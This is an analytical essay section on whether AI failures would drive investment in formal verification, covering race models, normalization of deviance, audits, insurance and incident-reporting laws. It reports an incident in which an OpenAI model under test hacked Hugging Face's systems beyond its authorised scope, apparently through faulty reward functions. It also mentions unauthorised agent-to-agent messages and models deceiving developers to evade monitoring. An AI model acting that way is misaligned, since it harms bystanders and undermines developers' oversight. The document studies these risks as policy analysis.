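Bugs in the software around an AI model are the easiest to rule out with proof. If a company stores its customers' conversations with a model, "no customer can read another customer's conversation" is a precise property of ordinary code. Engineers can prove it without understanding the model, much as Amazon proved security properties of its access rules.

Permissions are harder to verify. Blanchette points out in *Accidental breach* that professional security testing starts with authorisation and a defined scope, and that OpenAI could authorise an attack on its own systems but not on Hugging Face's. Engineers could list the systems in scope and prove that the permission rules, and the software that enforces them, never let an agent connect to any others. People would still have to keep the list accurate, because no program can determine whether a system's owner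 has agreed. The proof also wouldn't stop an agent from doing harm within its permissions.

Harmful judgement is the hardest to specify. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that helped decide which high-risk patients received care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients in the US spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even a proof that the model predicted costs perfectly would not have helped, because the developers had specified the wrong thing.

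Engineers can still put provable checks around such a model. A hospital could prove that its software rejects any dose above a fixed maximum, whatever an AI recommends. This check would work like the interlocks on the Therac-25. It would not catch a dose below the maximum that is wrong for a particular patient.

The table gives rough judgements of how each kind of failure scores on the features that seemed to matter in the historical cases.

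| | Bug in surrounding software | Agent exceeding its permissions | Harmful output or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise property | Usually | For access, yes; for purpose, rarely | Rarely |
| What a proof could cover | The code | The permission rules and their enforcement | Only checks around the model |
| Who bears the cost | The company and its customers | Often bystanders | Users and the public, often in small amounts |
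| Attributability | High | Clear company, unclear defect | Low |
| Irrecoverability | Easy to patch, but leaked data stay leaked | Rules are easy to change; retraining is uncertain | Retraining is uncertain; harm to people may be permanent |

Attributability is low in the last column partly because the harm may not come from a single event. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the AI model Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. It also cites OpenAI's figure of around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the problems, and in an individual case it may be impossible to tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

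None of the columns matches the Pentium case, in which the manufacturer paid for a precise fault that it could not repair. The closest match is probably the software that guards a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A company cannot recall a stolen copy and would bear much of the loss itself, and engineers can specify the property that no unauthorised program can read the weights.

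### The hope for a warning shot

People who expect a warning shot to help argue that governments and companies rarely act on an abstract danger but will respond to one they have seen. The event has to be bad enough to get attention but small enough to leave time to act. A hypothetical example is an AI that balances an electricity grid by cutting off power to hospitals.

Some observers thought the break-in at Hugging Face might lead to investment in proof. Booth reported that they regarded it as the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control, and added that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that policymakers could no longer treat such abilities as a future concern, and wanted legally enforceable standards to replace voluntary ones. Such standards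 could include proof but would not have to.

People who agree that an event matters may still disagree about its cause, and so about what to do. Many news reports said OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the cause was faulty reward functions, the scores used to train a model, in a task OpenAI had assigned. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warned that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Neither diagnosis, a rogue AI or a faulty reward function, leads naturally to formal verification. A legislator who fears a rogue AI may want a kill switch, which Blanchette thinks is useful only if the company knows what its model is doing. Someone who blames the reward function would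 change the training.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a more fundamental reason to doubt that warning shots would help. It models two rivals racing to release an AI with superhuman abilities, and argues that the cost of a disaster does not affect the race if both would suffer it equally.

Suppose that companies A and B can each release such an AI, at a cost of 10. There is an 80% chance that the AI is safe, in which case the first company to release it wins a market worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each company loses 500, whichever released it. If A goes first, its expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30. If B goes first, A's expected result is −0.2 × 500 = −100. A expects to lose either way, but its expected loss is 70 smaller if it goes first.

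Now suppose a warning shot convinces both companies that a disaster would cost each of them 1,000. A's expected result is −130 if it goes first and −200 if B does. The difference is still 70, because the extra expected loss of 100 applies in both cases. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

In this example, going first beats going second whenever the market is worth more than 12.5. But going first is profitable in itself only if the market is worth more than 137.5, or 262.5 after the warning shot. Between the lower and upper limits, each company rushes to release an AI that it expects to lose money on. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and a worse disaster widens it. (Tan's proof subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the conclusion is correct.)

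### Testing the assumptions

Tan acknowledges that the result depends on A believing that B will release its AI whatever A does. Tan is modeling a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first.

The example changes if B might hold back. Assume that neither company gains or loses anything if both wait. If A thinks B will release anyway with probability p, A expects to lose 100 × p by waiting and 30 by going first, so it should wait if p is below 30%. If the disaster would cost 1,000, A expects to lose 200 × p by waiting and 130 by going first, so it should wait if p is below 65%. The worse the disaster, the less A has to trust B before waiting makes sense. The example covers a single choice and ignores what happens later, but it shows that a warning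 shot can matter if each company thinks the other might hold back. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, which is weak evidence that rivals sometimes hold back.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a longer game in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the disaster risk is low, the firms race forever. If it is high, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing its plan. This is close to the opposite of Tan's result. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide their progress, so a failure that led to more openness could slow a race even if it did not change anyone's view of the danger.

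Tan also assumes that both companies' AIs are equally likely to be safe. If A instead thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and B's only 70%, B going first would cost A 150, and A would gain 120 by going first instead of B. If a disaster cost 1,000, this gain would rise to 170. A warning shot would then speed up the race, because A would become more anxious to stop B from releasing a product A considers more dangerous.

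The gain from going first also depends on the chance of safe release. If a failure convinced both companies that this chance was 50% instead of 80%, the gain would fall from 70 to 40. At 10% it would disappear. The gain depends just as much on the assumption that the winner takes the whole market. If the two companies shared the market equally, going first would gain nothing and cost 10.

Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led to new rules that changed these payoffs, such as an extra penalty for a company that releases an unsafe AI. In the example, A expects to pay 20% of any penalty, so a penalty above 350 outweighs its gain of 70. Tan calculates that a penalty of twice each company's disaster loss, here 1,000, would stop any release that makes the two companies worse off overall. The company would have to deposit the money before release, since nobody could collect it after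 a true catastrophe. In Tan's equations, the company loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, but in the text it loses the deposit for releasing without independent safety certification, whatever happens. The version in the text could encourage proof if certifiers accepted proofs as evidence.

Other work also finds that competition is a large part of the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the contest for first place from each company's failure to count the risk it imposes on others. When racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk compared with a common speed rule. When the chance is 25%, it accounts for about 44%. The failure to count the risk to others accounts for the rest. These shares are averages over the order in which the two causes are removed.

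*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponents' earlier actions. Executives may behave differently from people playing a game, but this is a reason to expect the company in second place to be the least willing to stop and write proofs.

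### Getting used to small failures

Companies may also come to treat small failures as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had recorded damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. By the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

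*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same conditions exist in AI companies: pressure to release, false confidence from past successes, safety information that does not reach decision makers, and weak outside oversight. Operators of the Therac-25 had similarly grown used to harmless malfunctions. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it wrote that it expected such incidents "to become more commonplace", which could be a warning or a sign that the company is beginning to accept them.

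But OpenAI also stopped some training and expanded its monitoring, which it would not do if it regarded the failure as routine. Barkett and colleagues admit that the evidence so far fits learning as well as normalization. They suggest comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies, which should tighten when new safety evidence appears if the companies are learning, and loosen when competitors move ahead if they are normalizing failure.

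Barkett and colleagues also worry about the opposite extreme, an AI failure so large that it might be neither recoverable nor clear enough to learn from. Investigators could work out what had destroyed *Challenger*, and reforms followed. The failures that led to lasting investment in proof lay between these extremes. They were costly, but the community or company involved survived, and within weeks people could explain what had gone wrong.

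### Many causes and many parties

Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents usually come from a combination of factors, and can happen even when every component meets its specification. On this view, proving the components correct does not make the whole system safe. A company asked for proof could easily reply that no single proof would have prevented the accident.

Branch sees less ambiguity in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI chose to build the model, set the test's conditions and goals, and leave safeguards off. Both accounts can be true, because many technical causes can result from one company's decisions. Responsibility becomes less clear when, say, a bank runs an agent that one firm built on another firm's model and a third firm's computers. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single party can then see all the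 signs of harm. Each also has less reason to pay for a proof that mainly protects the others. Shared responsibility need not prevent investment, though. Several partners shared the blame for Ariane 5, and the accident still led to a verification tool.

### Whether cheap proof makes a failure unnecessary

Some supporters of AI-written proof think companies will no longer need a disaster to persuade them to use it. If a proof costs less than finding and fixing bugs, managers should buy it as they would any other useful tool. Amazon's experience supports this view, because its engineers kept using formal methods partly to make software faster. The large AI-written proofs of 2026 also support it, because they built on work that began before the July break-in.

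Faster proofs may also weaken the effect of competition. In Tan's model, safety work takes time, which lets the rival win. If agents can write a proof in days while engineers prepare a release, a company loses little time by asking for one.

This argument is strong for ordinary software but much weaker for a model's judgement, which has no specification to prove it against, and cheaper proofs don't provide one. Even for ordinary software, companies may prove the properties that are easy to state and miss the one that matters, as happened with Balancer. A failure can still help by showing which property they left out.

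### Who could demand proof

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other firms, which bear some of the costs when the model is unsafe. Those firms will pay more for a safer model, so the seller has a reason to invest in safety. Competition among the buyers generally increases that investment. Audits and fines increase it further but may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies avoid this slowdown, but at public expense. The analysis assumes that the buyers are alike.

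Customers have less reason to pay to protect bystanders, such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer in OpenAI's test. A powerful customer can still demand a proof, as the National Security Agency effectively did with Rockwell Collins' processor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest for health and defence.

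Insurers could charge less to companies with better safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this has considerable potential for frontier AI (the most capable models), because competition favours short-term gains and companies tend to underinvest in safety research that also benefits others. But an insurer can offer a discount for proof only if it can estimate how much the proof reduces its expected claims, and there have been few large AI losses on which to base an estimate. The value of a proof about access rules is easier to estimate than that of a claim that a model has good judgement. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require AI companies that sell to governments to have explicit cover for them.

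Auditors could make proofs more valuable by checking them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They recommend that all frontier AI start at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, and that the leading companies reach the next level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party verification" to mean independent checking of a company's claims, which does not have to involve mathematics.

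A machine-checked proof suits an auditor who does not trust the company, because the auditor can rerun the checker and needs to read only the specification. The auditor must still confirm that the proved software is the software the company runs, as government reviewers did when they compared Rockwell Collins' model with its chip.

No regulator had the power to block OpenAI's test, whereas regulators at Darlington and in Paris could refuse permission for new systems. Gan notes that the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. A future licensing authority could ask for proofs that the software isolating agents and guarding model weights meets its specification, but it could not reasonably ask for a proof that a model will always behave well, because nobody knows how to write a specification for good behavior.

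### What the law counts as an incident

The EU AI Act requires companies to report any "serious incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, an incident is serious if an AI system has led to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report the rest. The definition does not cover near misses.

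California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which Gomez and colleagues give the thresholds as over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The second is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and the third is loss of control of a model, but either one counts only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This last category does not require any harm, but it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception.

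New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses California's definition. An earlier version would have set its own harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it does not fit California's loss-of-control category. Whether it fits the deception category is debatable because the attack began in a test, though that test measured hacking, not deception.

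Gomez and colleagues tested a broader set of criteria on ten incidents and concluded that existing rules are likely to miss many important ones. The rules mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, and they cover each incident separately, so thousands of small harms with the same cause may never qualify. By contrast, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, and European financial firms must add together computer failures that share a root cause.

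These reporting duties require a company to describe an incident, but not to prove that it cannot happen again. The European standard for railway signalling, by contrast, at least recommends formal methods. Reports could still encourage proof indirectly by showing other companies which property to specify, and near misses are as useful as disasters for this. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting like that used in aviation. Under a rule that applied only after someone was hurt, OpenAI would not have had to report the unauthorised messages between agents that its staff noticed in May.
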